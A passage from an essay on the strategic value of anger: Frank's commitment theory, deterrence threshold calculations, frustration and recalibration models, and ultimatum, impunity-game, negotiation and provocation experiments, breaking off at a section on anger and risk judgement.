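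Jones loses $300 if he presses charges and $200 if he doesn't, so his anger costs him only $100. Adding the two figures to get a $500 loss would be a mistake, because he gets the briefcase back if he presses charges. *Self-Interest and Moral Contexts* (2016), an editorial in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, retells the story without mentioning that Jones recovers the briefcase, which makes going to court look worse for him than it is.

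Frank compares an emotion to a tax. A hungry person who doesn't eat stays hungry, and a wronged person who does nothing stays resentful. Jones is free to drop the matter, but he will go to court if the resentment would bother him as much as losing $150.

### How well would thieves have to read people?

A temper deters only people who notice it. To see how often they would have to judge it correctly, take a harsher case than Frank's, with invented figures. A theft costs the victim $200, which he never recovers, and retaliating costs him another $300. Would-be thieves judge people's tempers correctly with probability r. They steal from anyone they think is calm and leave alone anyone they think is angry. Calm people never retaliate and angry people always do. Their average losses per would-be thief are:

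Calm: r × $200

Angry: (1 − r) × $500

The temper pays when 200r is greater than 500(1 − r), which means that r must exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent.

| How often thieves judge correctly | Calm person's loss | Angry person's loss | Angry person's loss if, like Jones, he recovers the $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $100 | $250 | $150 |
| 60 percent | $120 | $200 | $120 |
| 80 percent | $160 | $100 | $60 |
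| 90 percent | $180 | $50 | $30 |
| 100 percent | $200 | $0 | $0 |

Calm people lose more as thieves become better judges of temper, because thieves more often recognise them as easy targets. With Frank's figures, a quick temper is an advantage once thieves are right more than 60 percent of the time. If a victim loses L in a theft and retaliating adds c to that loss, the threshold is (L + c) / (2L + c), which approaches 100 percent as c grows.

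In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on average once the Predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. This threshold is lower than the angry man's mainly because the stakes differ. A one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a good chance of $1,000,000, while the angry man spends $300 to retaliate for a $200 theft. If thieves were after $1,000,000 and retaliation cost $1,000, his threshold would also be barely above 50 percent.

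One-boxing and a quick temper also differ in when they cost money. A one-boxer gives up the $1,000 even when the Predictor has read her correctly, whereas an angry man pays for retaliation only when a thief has misread him. One-boxing is like keeping a promise, which requires a sacrifice even after the promise has worked, while a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. If the opaque box could hold only $200 and the transparent box held $300, one-boxing would never pay, however good the Predictor was. But a temper that could prevent a $200 theft, with retaliation costing $300, would pay if thieves read people correctly more than about 71 percent of the time.

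The case differs from Newcomb's problem in other ways too. A quick temper causes the signs that thieves respond to, such as a red face or a raised voice, whereas taking one box does not cause the prediction. As with the shopkeeper, the victim already knows about the theft when he decides whether to fight, and fighting may discourage later thieves.

Can people judge a stranger's temper correctly 71 percent of the time? Frank lists many signs they could use, including posture, breathing, tone of voice and facial tension. He also describes a political rally in Berkeley where a young man on some drug sat motionless on the steps with a blank expression. An Irish setter came out of the crowd, walked around him and urinated on his back. Frank's point is that the dog found the one person there who would not retaliate. But the man was sitting so still that the dog may have mistaken him for an object.

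Frank also asks readers to imagine losing an envelope containing $1,000 in cash and marked with their name. Most people can think of someone outside their family who would return it. They could never have caught that person keeping such an envelope, so their confidence must come from judging how bad the person would feel about keeping it. Frank admits that this judgement could be wrong. It is also usually about a close friend, whereas thieves often know little about the people they rob.

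### Anger as a change in what one wants

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a review article, argues that Frank's theory relies on Gauthier's constrained maximisation, and asks how much of the theory holds without it. The objection is serious if anger is supposed to make Jones go to court even though he would still rather not. Frank would then need to explain why Jones acts against his own preference, just as Gauthier struggled to explain why the farmer who keeps his promise does so.

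But Frank also says that one can treat an emotion as a taste, and this version of the argument doesn't depend on Gauthier's. An angry Jones, like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, wants revenge more than the money. In *Emotions*, a chapter in an online introduction to behavioural economics, a customer threatens to complain if she gets bad service. Her payoff would be −1 if she complained and 1 if she kept quiet, so the company ignores the threat. If complaining also gave her satisfaction worth 3, her payoff from it would rise to 2. The company would then believe her and provide good service.

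This leaves open when people get angry and how much they then want to punish someone. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, propose a formula based on disappointed expectations. Frustration is the gap between what someone expected at the start and the best he can still get:

Frustration = expected payoff at the start − best expected payoff now available

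If the result is negative, frustration is zero. A frustrated person then chooses the act with the highest value of

u(act) = own expected payoff − θ × blame × other person's expected payoff

where θ measures how prone he is to anger, and blame is never greater than frustration. In games with more than two players, he subtracts a similar term for each of the others. If θ or blame is zero, he cares only about his own payoff. The larger they are, the more he will give up to make the other person worse off.

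Battigalli and colleagues apply this to a small bargaining game. Ann can make a fair offer, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or a greedy one, which gives her 3 and him 1. Bob can reject a greedy offer, and then both get nothing. Suppose he was sure that Ann would be fair. Her greedy offer leaves him at best 1 instead of 2, so his frustration is 1, and in the simplest version of the model he blames her for all of it:

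u(accept) = 1 − θ × 1 × 3

u(reject) = 0 − θ × 1 × 0 = 0

Bob rejects the offer if θ is greater than 1/3. If Ann knows this, she makes the fair offer, and he gets 2 without losing his temper.

Bob's temper can deter a greedy offer only if he expects something better. If he expected a greedy offer, it doesn't frustrate him, so he accepts 1 however large θ is. If he thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either, his frustration is 1/2, and he rejects the greedy offer only if θ is greater than 2/3. A hot-tempered person who expects bad treatment may therefore be treated no better than a calm one.

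There is also an equilibrium in which Ann is sometimes greedy and Bob accepts two-thirds of her greedy offers. She is greedy with probability 3/4 − 1/(4θ), so she makes greedy offers more often when Bob is more irritable. This is because a more irritable Bob must expect less if he is to be willing to accept some greedy offers, and he expects less when they are more common. He gets about 1.67 on average when θ is 1/2 and about 1.33 when θ is 1, so the extra irritability lowers his average payoff, though both are better than the 1 that a calm Bob would get.

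Battigalli and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which one player moves, the other responds and the game ends. If no two outcomes tie in the relevant payoffs, a responder who is prone to anger gets at least as much material payoff in equilibrium as one who isn't. But the result assumes that the first player knows the responder's temper, as in the bottom row of the table of thefts, where thieves never misjudge anyone.

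A temper can also benefit the person who has it while leaving someone else worse off. In another of their examples, Ann chooses between a plan that gives Bob 1 and Darryl 3 and a plan that gives them 2 each. She would slightly prefer the first, but Bob can ruin it for everybody and is angry enough to do so. She therefore chooses the second, so Bob's temper gets him 1 more and leaves Darryl with 1 less.

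Anger makes no difference to the outcome in pure-strategy equilibria where the responder has no useful threat. Battigalli and colleagues give the trust game as an example. One player sends money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to return. The second player's quick temper gives the first no reason to send more, because she is worried about his greed. Guilt or affection would help him more.

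### Bargaining over how much one counts

Psychologists at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara have a different theory, which they call recalibrational. Their paper *The design and evolved function of anger* presents anger as a bargaining system shaped by natural selection. A person gets angry when she infers that someone gives her welfare too little weight. She can then threaten to harm him, or to withhold something he values, until he gives it more weight. If this works, she has recalibrated him, and he should treat her better in future.

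CEP illustrates the theory with a ruined silk scarf. If a man used your scarf as a tourniquet to stop his child from bleeding to death, you would probably feel little or no anger. If another man used it to wipe ketchup off his face because he was too lazy to reach for a napkin, you would probably be furious. You lose the scarf either way, but only the second man has shown that he hardly cares about you. CEP tested this and related predictions in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and reports the same results in all six cultures.

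In Frank's theory, a temper is useful because it deters offences, so an outburst means that deterrence has failed. In CEP's theory, the outburst is part of the bargaining, which helps explain why angry people argue and why a good excuse calms them down. The theory explains Jones less well, because he is leaving town and gains nothing by making Smith care about him.

CEP also found that stronger men and more attractive women were more prone to anger, felt entitled to better treatment and won more conflicts of interest. Its explanation is that strong people can do more harm and attractive people can offer greater benefits, which gives both more bargaining power. But Frank's theory could also account for the finding about strength. If retaliation costs a strong man $100 instead of $300, his temper pays once thieves' predictions are right 60 percent of the time instead of 71. Strong men may also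 win conflicts because they are strong, whether or not they get angry.

Even the scarf example does not clearly favour CEP's theory, because deterrence could explain it too. Nobody's temper would have stopped the father from saving his child, so anger at him would deter nothing, but the man with the ketchup might have used a napkin if he had expected an angry reaction. A better test would be anger at someone who has done no harm. CEP predicts that people may get angry even when they receive a benefit, if they realise the giver was only sparing himself trouble. A theory of deterrence does not obviously predict this. Julian Lim tested CEP's prediction in a dissertation, though CEP describes the paper as still unwritten.

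CEP says its findings undermine theories that attribute anger mainly to frustration. Battigalli and colleagues nevertheless present their frustration model as consistent with the bargaining theory, because in their games anger tends to get the angry person a better deal. The two accounts may be closer than CEP suggests. If strong people expect better treatment, the same offer will disappoint them more, and under the frustration model they will then be angrier.

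### Can people fake it?

Faking anger convincingly would deter others with fewer drawbacks than being angry. Frank compares bluffers with viceroy butterflies, whose wings resemble those of the foul-tasting monarch. Birds avoid both species, so the viceroy is protected without having to produce the taste. But if perfect imitation took no resources, imitators would multiply until the markings no longer reliably indicated a foul taste and birds ignored them. Frank infers that where a signal has lasted, imitating it must be slow, resource-intensive or imperfect. He also thinks people are more likely to see through feigned anger than feigned joy.

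He expects a mixed population in which some people still bluff. If nobody cheated, nobody would bother to look for cheats, and cheating would become easy. But if cheats were everywhere, people would look harder for them.

In an admiring review, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Collins (2012) is not convinced that emotions are hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail to spread because people eventually find them out. In that case, though, much of the effect that Frank attributes to emotional signals comes from reputation.

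Bluffers also reduce the value of a real temper. Suppose that calm people in the theft example learn to scowl, and that thieves mistake half of them for angry people. The calm people then lose $100 on average instead of up to $200, and they never pay for a fight. Real anger does better than bluffing only if thieves recognise it more than 80 percent of the time, which may become less likely once they learn that many scowls are bluffs. Performed anger can sometimes work. Reed and DeScioli report that an actress's angry face got her larger offers when she made an outrageous demand, but not when she made a reasonable one.

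Richard Nixon planned a similar bluff on a larger scale and called it the Madman Theory. He wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. The Paris agreement came only in 1973, after Ho's death.

### Would a reputation be cheaper?

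A calm person can also retaliate to discourage future thefts. Suppose fighting back costs him $300 today but prevents a $200 theft in each of the next two years. He will fight if he thinks far enough ahead, and he can save his money when nobody is watching or when he is about to leave town. An angry man fights on those occasions too. If both men's reputations deter thieves equally well, the calm man therefore loses less money. Collins makes a similar point about honesty, noting that people adjust their behaviour to their chances of getting caught.

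Frank answers that people discount the future too heavily to calculate in this way. Someone who values next year's dollar at 90 cents thinks the two prevented thefts are worth $180 and $162, so he spends the $300. Someone who values it at 50 cents thinks they are worth $100 and $50, so he lets the thief go. Anger might push the impatient man into a fight that really is worth having. Collins calls this a roundabout solution, since evolution could have made people more patient instead. But he thinks natural selection may have added anger to existing impatience, especially if impatience was still useful for other purposes.

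Anger may also work where a calm person's reputation would not. Suppose everybody knows a shop will face exactly ten would-be thieves. A calm owner gains nothing by punishing the tenth, so the tenth steals. Since nothing can deter the tenth, punishing the ninth as an example to him is pointless, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten found this conclusion paradoxical in a similar story about a chain store and its competitors. An owner who gets angry avoids this problem because he deters each thief separately, as he would if there were only one. Outside such examples, people seldom know which encounter will be the last, so a calm person's reputation is usually worth something.

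Frank thinks the 1982 Falklands War shows people fighting without calculating whether it will deter others. Britain might once have defended the islands to discourage attacks on richer parts of its empire, but he says the empire was gone by then. He adds that Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a generous pension for much less than it spent on the war. The example is less clear than he suggests, since Britain still held Gibraltar and Hong Kong and had some reason to look willing to fight.

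### When both sides have a temper

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver is known to be crazy and will never swerve, the sane one swerves. The chapter *Emotions* uses this game to show how craziness can win, but if both drivers are crazy, they crash.

Frank opens his first chapter with such a case. The Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, feuded for more than 35 years, each attack avenging the one before. On New Year's night in 1888, the Hatfields tried to end the feud by killing the remaining members of the main McCoy family. They set fire to the McCoys' farmhouse and killed two of the children, but the father escaped, and he and his relatives spent the following years trying to kill Hatfields. Either family could have stopped the violence by not avenging the latest attack.

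Both families had well-known tempers, but they did not deter each other. A threat of revenge works on someone who is weighing whether to attack, but an attacker who is himself avenging a death may not care about the consequences. Battigalli and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of attacker. The player who moves first is never angry, because he has not yet been disappointed, and the game ends after the second player responds.

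This can be expensive. Suppose we change the theft example so that each time the victim retaliates, there is an even chance that the thief does him another $200 of harm, and he answers every injury at a cost of $300. Each time a thief misreads him, he can then expect two rounds and a loss of $1,000. His temper now pays only if thieves are right more than 83 percent of the time. If the chance of another round is 80 percent, they have to be right about 93 percent of the time.

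### People whom anger cannot deter

Some thieves are too desperate, drunk or ignorant to consider the owner's temper. Against them, a calm person loses $200 and an angry one loses $500. If other thieves judge tempers correctly 90 percent of the time, a temper stops paying when more than about 30 percent of all thieves are of this kind. Even if the others always judged correctly, the limit would be 40 percent. An angry person would do better if he could stay calm with anyone he couldn't deter.

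Battigalli and colleagues vary what counts as blame to make anger more or less selective. In one example, a handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and can take it out on his apprentice, who has done nothing. With simple anger, any frustration makes the handyman hostile to whoever is there, and if he is irritable enough, he gives up some of his own payoff to hurt the apprentice. If he blames people only for what they did, he leaves the apprentice alone.

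In the bargaining game, anger that blames people only for what they meant to do does not deter greedy offers. Suppose Bob is sure that Ann planned to be fair. If she makes a greedy offer, he treats it as a slip and accepts it without blaming her, so she can be greedy without risking rejection. Joe, who ignored threats, would have had the same problem if he had made an exception for accidental ones. The result assumes that Bob never changes his mind about Ann's plan, which Battigalli and colleagues themselves find questionable. A real Bob would probably become suspicious, and then his anger could deter greed while still excusing genuine slips.

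### Love as a promise

Frank gives love a similar role. He thinks selfish people often do worse in relationships than people moved by affection, even in material terms, because their partners have less reason to rely on them. *Newcomb's problem happened to me*, a post on LessWrong, describes a man who apparently had this difficulty. Joe wants to marry Kate, but she will accept only if he is certain he will never try to leave her. He thinks they have a 90 percent chance of being happy, which he values at 125, and a 10 percent chance of being unhappy, which he values at −125, so the marriage is worth 100 to him on average.

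Joe expects Kate to believe a sincere proposal, but only half of insincere ones. If she believes him, there is an 80 percent chance that she will say yes. The post puts the value of a sincere proposal at 80 and of an insincere one at 40. The second figure is slightly too low, because an insincere Joe could leave if he were unhappy. That option would raise the value of the marriage to 112.5 and of the insincere proposal to 45. Sincerity is still much better, and it would remain better unless Kate believed at least 89 percent of insincere proposals.

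But Joe could not make himself sincere just because sincerity was worth more. He was a causal decision theorist and expected to leave if the marriage made him unhappy. According to the post, he solved the problem by adopting a moral commitment never to leave Kate, and then proposed.

Several commenters denied that this was Newcomb's problem, because Joe could still commit himself before Kate decided. One thought the case was closer to the version with transparent boxes. On this view, an unhappy Joe is like someone who can see the million and has to decide whether to take the extra $1,000. That comparison seems right, provided Kate can predict what he will do.

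Joe's commitment to Kate is harder to keep than an angry person's threat to thieves. If the threat frightens every thief away, its owner never has to carry it out, but if Joe's devotion convinces Kate, it has to last as long as the marriage. One commenter put the chance that an unhappy Joe would get divorced at about 95 percent. Another thought that human emotions do support real commitments, but only for months or a couple of years, even when people feel they will last forever. A third suggested a prenuptial agreement that would make divorce expensive. He wanted it to require the couple to give away or burn a large part of their property if they separated, because a penalty that Joe alone paid to Kate would give her a reason to leave him.

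## What happens when angry people bargain and compete?

Most of the thieves and suppliers in the examples of how having a temper might help someone were imaginary. Experimenters can watch real people decide whether to give up money to hurt someone who has treated them badly, usually by having them play the ultimatum game.

### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have a sum to divide, say $20. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts it, they divide the money that way, and if she rejects it, both get nothing. Ann and Bob played a small version of this game in Battigalli and colleagues' model of frustration. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer her as little as he could.

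In decades of experiments, real responders have rejected offers of about 20 percent of the money roughly half the time, and smaller offers more often, according to Xiao and Houser in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*.

Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1996 that these responders are angry. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes their account, in which the responder takes a low offer as an insult because the proposer would make it only if he thought she would put up with it. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* cites a finding that responders reject unfair offers less often when they believe a computer is making them. Pillutla and Murnighan's account would explain this, since it is harder to feel insulted by a computer, even though the money is worth the same.

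In a 2003 brain-scan study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people who rejected low offers tended to show more activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to unpleasant emotions. This suggests they were feeling something when they turned the money down, but the insula is also active in pain and disgust, so the scans don't show that the feeling was anger.

### Who benefits from a readiness to reject?

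Proposers in the ultimatum game seem to expect rejections and try to avoid them. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, note that people offer more equal splits in this game than in the dictator game, where the second player has to take whatever she gets. Some of the proposers' generosity is therefore probably prudence.

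Xiao and Houser's results show how much prudence was worth. They had 62 pairs of students at George Mason University play the standard game once, anonymously, with $20 to divide. Two proposers offered more than half. The rest did as follows:

| Offer to the responder | Proposers who made it | Responders who accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 6 | 1 of 6 | $3.00 |
| $4 | 14 | 7 of 14 | $8.00 |
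| $8 | 19 | about 90 percent | about $10.80 |
| $10 | 21 | all | $10.00 |

A proposer who tried to keep $16 earned less on average than one who split the money equally. The best offer was a slightly unfair one that most responders would tolerate.

But the people who rejected offers did not gain from rejecting them. A responder who accepted every offer in this experiment would have earned $7.39 on average, and one who rejected everything up to $4 would have earned $6.29. Proposers could not tell the two apart, so both faced the same offers, and the calm responder benefited from other people's anger without giving up any money herself.

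A hot-tempered responder would have earned more than a calm one if enough proposers had known about her temper. If the 20 proposers who offered $4 or less had known that she would refuse, and had offered her $8 instead, she would have averaged $8.87. Even if only nine of the 20 had known, she would have earned slightly more than the calm responder. The ultimatum game therefore supports the idea that a readiness to reject low offers raises offers, but an anonymous version cannot show that this readiness benefits the individual who has it.

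### Complaining instead of rejecting

Xiao and Houser wanted to know whether people reject offers partly because they have no other way to express what they feel. In a second version of the game, each of another 86 responders could send the proposer a written message along with their decision. The message could not improve the offer, because the proposer had already made it and the two would never play again.

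Most responders wrote a message. Of the 19 who were offered $4 or less, 15 sent messages that a panel of students judged to express a negative emotion. One who accepted $4 told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Six of the 19 (32 percent) rejected the offer, compared with 12 of 20 (60 percent) in the standard game.

The evidence is not strong, because there were fewer than 40 low offers. Xiao and Houser report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. But later work on the prisoner's dilemma supports their finding. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports that people punished a partner less if they could tell him how they felt, but not if they could only express it privately. So expressing anger seems to reduce punishment only if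 the person who caused it hears about it.

This is good for the responder in the short run, since a message costs her nothing and a rejection costs her $4, but it may weaken deterrence. When responders could send messages, 12 of the 15 who were offered $4 accepted it, so the proposers who made that offer averaged $12.80, more than they could have expected from any other offer. Proposers knew that messages were possible and did not become greedier as a group, but none of them had yet seen how responders would behave. If they played repeatedly, they might learn that they could make greedy offers and simply accept being scolded.

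Xiao and Houser suggest another reason why a responder might send a message instead of rejecting an offer. She may worry that silently accepting $4 would look like agreeing that she deserves no more, and a complaint lets her take the money while making clear that she disagrees.

### Rejecting when only the responder loses

In a single anonymous game, a responder who rejects an offer cannot deter that proposer from making a similar one again. She may instead want to hurt him, or want both of them to end up with the same amount. The impunity game removes both reasons, because the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer and loses hers. In the private version, he never learns that she rejected it.

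In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that 60 to 70 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, 30 to 40 percent rejected unfair offers. The rate was similar when the rejection was private. Responders who rejected offers in the impunity game gave up money and only made the outcome more unequal.

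Yamagishi and his colleagues took this as support for the commitment theory of emotion, since anger seemed to make people ignore immediate consequences. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012), they later argued against other researchers' use of these rejections as evidence for strong reciprocity, which is a willingness to pay to reward fairness and punish unfairness even when one has nothing to gain.

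*Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* describes an experiment that secured responders' anonymity. Some still rejected unfair offers, so doubts about whether their rejections were private may not fully explain why responders reject such offers. Significantly more responders rejected unfair offers when the rejection was public and could therefore affect their reputations.

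Buskens and colleagues found far less of this behaviour. In each of their 48 games, a proposer chose between splitting the money equally and keeping 80 percent, without knowing whether he was playing the ultimatum or the impunity game. Responders did know, and they could expect unfair offers equally often in both. Proposers learned only their total earnings at the end, so responders could not use rejections to teach them a lesson or build a reputation. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

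Buskens and colleagues object that Yamagishi's team used preset offers or showed responders only unfair ones, so participants might have doubted that a real person would gain or lose by their choice. But people reject fewer offers when they think a computer is making them, so these doubts would presumably have lowered Yamagishi's rejection rates. Playing 48 games may be a better explanation, because a pointless gesture could lose its appeal after the first few games.

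Participants also reported slightly more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but rejected far fewer of them. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject unfair offers because they care about fairness, not because they are angry.

That conclusion seems too strong. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, an angry person wants the other player to have less. Suppose that there are $10 to divide and the proposer offers $2, and let k stand for how much the responder would pay to take a dollar away from him. Her choices in the impunity game are then worth

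u(accept) = 2 − k × 8

u(reject) = 0 − k × 8

In the impunity game, accepting is always worth 2 more than rejecting, however angry she is. In the ultimatum game, rejecting leaves the proposer with nothing and is worth 0, so she rejects once k exceeds 1/4. An angry person who knows what she is doing could therefore reject in the ultimatum game and accept in the impunity game, so a much lower rejection rate in the impunity game does not rule out anger. She might also be angrier in the impunity game, because she can't retaliate. The impunity game tests whether anger makes people lash out when it achieves nothing.

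The measurements from the responders' faces are better evidence against anger as the reason for rejections. Buskens and colleagues attached sensors to four responders in each of ten sessions, and activity in the frowning muscles did not predict who would reject an offer. A brain signal associated with violated expectations did predict rejection among responders who cared about other people's payoffs. Buskens and colleagues treat this signal as a sign of a preference for fairness, but a disappointed expectation is also what Battigalli and colleagues call frustration. The participants reported little anger, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4 even in the impunity game, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who are furious.

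Together, the experiments suggest that responders reject unfair offers mainly because rejecting hurts the proposer. But roughly half of the ultimatum rejections in Yamagishi's studies, and a fifth in Buskens and colleagues', would probably have happened even if rejecting didn't hurt the proposer. A few people do seem to follow through when they have nothing left to gain, as a commitment theorist would expect.

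### Showing anger to a negotiator

In most negotiations, people can show their anger before they have to act on it. The psychologists Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead tested the effect of showing anger in 2004 by having people negotiate with a computer program that sent prepared messages. Jang and Bottom, summarising the results in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, report that people conceded more to an opponent whose messages were angry than to one whose messages were happy or unemotional. Participants thought the angry opponent was close to the limit of what he would accept and might walk away if they asked for more.

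If that is how anger works, it should fail whenever the other side doesn't need to worry that the angry person will walk away. Van Kleef and colleagues, and Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens in 2006, found that anger won no concessions from people who had a good alternative to making a deal. Tng and Au found in 2014 that it also failed when people thought it was insincere. Like any other threat, anger works only if the other side believes it and has something to lose.

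Other researchers have found the same basic result many times. Adam and Brett reviewed 142 studies in 2015, and the effect appeared consistently when the negotiators had some reason to cooperate and some reason to compete. But Jang and Bottom point out that these studies seldom involved a real angry negotiator with real money at stake. About 85 percent used an actor, a computer program or an imagined scenario, and only 6 percent tied people's pay directly to the bargain they struck. It is easy to give in to an angry message when you lose only some course credit or a few worthless points. Only a fifth of the studies followed the parties after the negotiation, so most could not have detected resentment that appeared later.

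### Pretending to be angry

Jang and Bottom therefore had both sides negotiate for cash. Sixty-six pairs of buyers and sellers bargained over a software package by instant message. The researchers told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and offered a bonus of up to $2.50 to buyers whose sellers noticed the assigned emotion. The buyers told to express anger came across as angrier but got no better terms. The only two pairs that failed to agree at this stage both had buyers from this group.

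The two sides then negotiated a contract to produce the software, and the seller decided how much effort to put in. Spending 5,000 points gave the project a 50 percent chance of success, and spending 8,500 gave it an 80 percent chance. Success made the software worth 30,000 points to the buyer instead of 10,000. The buyer never learned how much effort the seller had put in, so a seller who resented him could do less without being found out.

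Instructing buyers to be angry did not significantly reduce the effort they got from their sellers. But buyers varied widely in how angry they sounded, and sellers who perceived more anger thought the buyer had less goodwill towards them and put in less effort. Each extra point on a nine-point anger scale was associated, through this drop in perceived goodwill, with about 56 fewer points of effort, which would lower the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. The perceived anger may not have caused the drop in effort, because Jang and Bottom assigned the instructions at random but not the amount of anger a seller perceived. A seller who already distrusted the buyer might have read his messages as angrier.

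Many buyers were reluctant to act angry even for money. Eleven of the 37 told to express anger earned no bonus, compared with three of the 28 told to stay neutral. In another experiment, Jang and Bottom asked business students to choose between imaginary negotiations that differed in their messages and payoffs. Judging by their choices, sending an angry message was as bad as losing 26,839 points and receiving one was as bad as losing 11,472, although no deal in the exercise was worth more than 15,000. The students were not giving up real money, so the figures shouldn't be taken literally, but the results suggest that sending an angry message may be more unpleasant than receiving one.

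Jang and Bottom asked 110 adults about a past negotiation, and most said they hadn't faked any anger. Faking anger had no clear relation to how well the negotiation went. People who remembered feeling angry also remembered worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that anger caused them, because a negotiation that is going badly can make people angry.

These findings make bluffing look less attractive than it did in the invented case of the calm people who learned to scowl at thieves. Scowling had no downside for them, whereas real bluffers seem to dislike faking anger and may lose some goodwill. Faked anger might still be worthwhile in a single deal with a seller who has no other buyer and no chance to retaliate.

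### Provoking an opponent

An opponent who knows how anger affects someone can also provoke it. In the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian player Marco Materazzi made a crude remark about Zinedine Zidane's sister, and Zidane headbutted him. The referee sent Zidane off, and Italy won. Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas named their 2014 study, *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions*, after the incident. They tested whether anger helps or harms a competitor, and whether his opponent takes this into account.

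Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes the two experiments. In the first, 140 male students competed in pairs on a device that measured grip strength, and the stronger man in each pair won $5. Before the second round, one man could make the other do up to 20 minutes of dull, unpaid office work, and he earned 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned. His opponent heard about it either immediately before the second round or ten minutes earlier.

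Men who had just heard they had been given the full 20 minutes squeezed harder. Those who had heard this ten minutes earlier did not, even though they had the same amount of work to do. This suggests that the extra strength came from a passing emotion, since a settled wish to get even would probably have lasted longer than ten minutes.

In the second experiment, another 120 men faced the same kind of provocation and then fought duels in a computer strategy game, again for $5. On each turn, a player could shoot or step closer. Stepping closer made him more likely to hit his opponent later, but gave his opponent a chance to shoot first. Of the men who had just learned they had to do the full 20 minutes of work, 70 percent shot first, compared with 25 percent of those who had less work. The angrier men tended to fire from too far away. The difference in how many shot first is large, but its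 exact size is uncertain because there were only 60 pairs, so the percentages describe a few dozen men at most, and because the men who assigned the work decided who got the full 20 minutes.

Gneezy and Imas then worked out what the provocation was worth to the man who chose it:

| | Strength contest | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of assigning 20 minutes | loss of $1.45 | gain of $0.28 |
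| Opponents given the full 20 minutes | 45 percent | 63 percent |
| Opponents given no work | 20 percent | 6 percent |

The men provoked their opponents more often when it was profitable. Both games paid the same 50 cents for every five minutes assigned, so that payment cannot explain the difference. Gneezy thinks the men probably did not make this adjustment consciously. They were not especially good at it either. In the strength contest, they assigned the full 20 minutes to 45 percent of opponents, even though doing so lost them money on average.

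The strength contest is also some of the most direct evidence that anger deters. Opponents had reason to fear an angry man's grip, and one in five chose not to give him work, even though doing so could have earned them up to $2. In the duel, an angry man was easier to beat, and almost every opponent provoked him. Both experiments used only male students and small prizes, so the figures may not apply to a salary negotiation or a lawsuit. But they show that the same provocation can make a man harder to beat in one contest and easier to beat in another, and that his opponents can partly anticipate which effect it will have.

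The shopkeeper's temper may therefore have a disadvantage that the earlier calculations did not include. Suppliers who know about his temper will hesitate to cheat him on a delivery, and may concede something when he shouts, provided they have no better customer. But a supplier who wants him to sign a complicated contract might benefit from insulting him first. He could protect himself by putting off the decision, if anger about a contract fades as quickly as it did in the strength contest.

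## How does anger change judgement and risk-taking?

In Frank's theory and in Battigalli and colleagues' formula, an angry person wants someone else to lose but judges the situation as well as he would if he were calm. His anger changes the utilities in the expected-utility formula but not the probabilities. These economic models therefore leave out the possibility that an angry shopkeeper will misread a contract.

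Anger can change what a person wants or distort his estimate of the odds. Suppose that taking a supplier to court would cost a shopkeeper $100 and bring in $300 if he won, and that his real chance of winning is 30 percent. Suing then loses him $10 on average. If he sues because seeing the supplier in court is worth $50 to him, the satisfaction outweighs the expected loss and he has made no mistake. If he sues because anger has convinced him that his chance is 40 percent, he wrongly expects to gain $20.

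### Certainty and control

Most early research on moods and judgement compared good moods with bad ones. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood, then asked how many people die each year from various causes. People in a bad mood gave higher figures. If the effect depends only on whether a mood is good or bad, anger and fear should both make people pessimistic, since both are unpleasant.

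Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argued that what matters is how a person sees the situation that caused the emotion. They drew on appraisal theory, according to which each emotion comes with a typical set of judgements, or appraisals. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth had asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate them on six dimensions. Anger and fear turned out to be similar on some of these and far apart on others:

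| | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Low | Low |
| Certainty about what is happening | High | Low |
| Control by people rather than circumstances | High | Low |
| Responsibility of someone else | High | Medium |
| Effort expected | Medium | High |
| Attention | Medium | Medium |

Lerner and Keltner proposed that emotions create "appraisal tendencies": people are inclined to appraise new events, even unrelated ones, in the same way as the problem that caused the emotion, until they have dealt with that problem. An angry person should therefore go on seeing the world as predictable and under human control, and so as less risky, while a frightened person should see it as more risky.

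This reasoning may have a gap. An angry man thinks the person who wronged him was in control of the act, but it doesn't obviously follow that the angry man should feel in control of his own chances of having a stroke.

### Do angry people see less risk?

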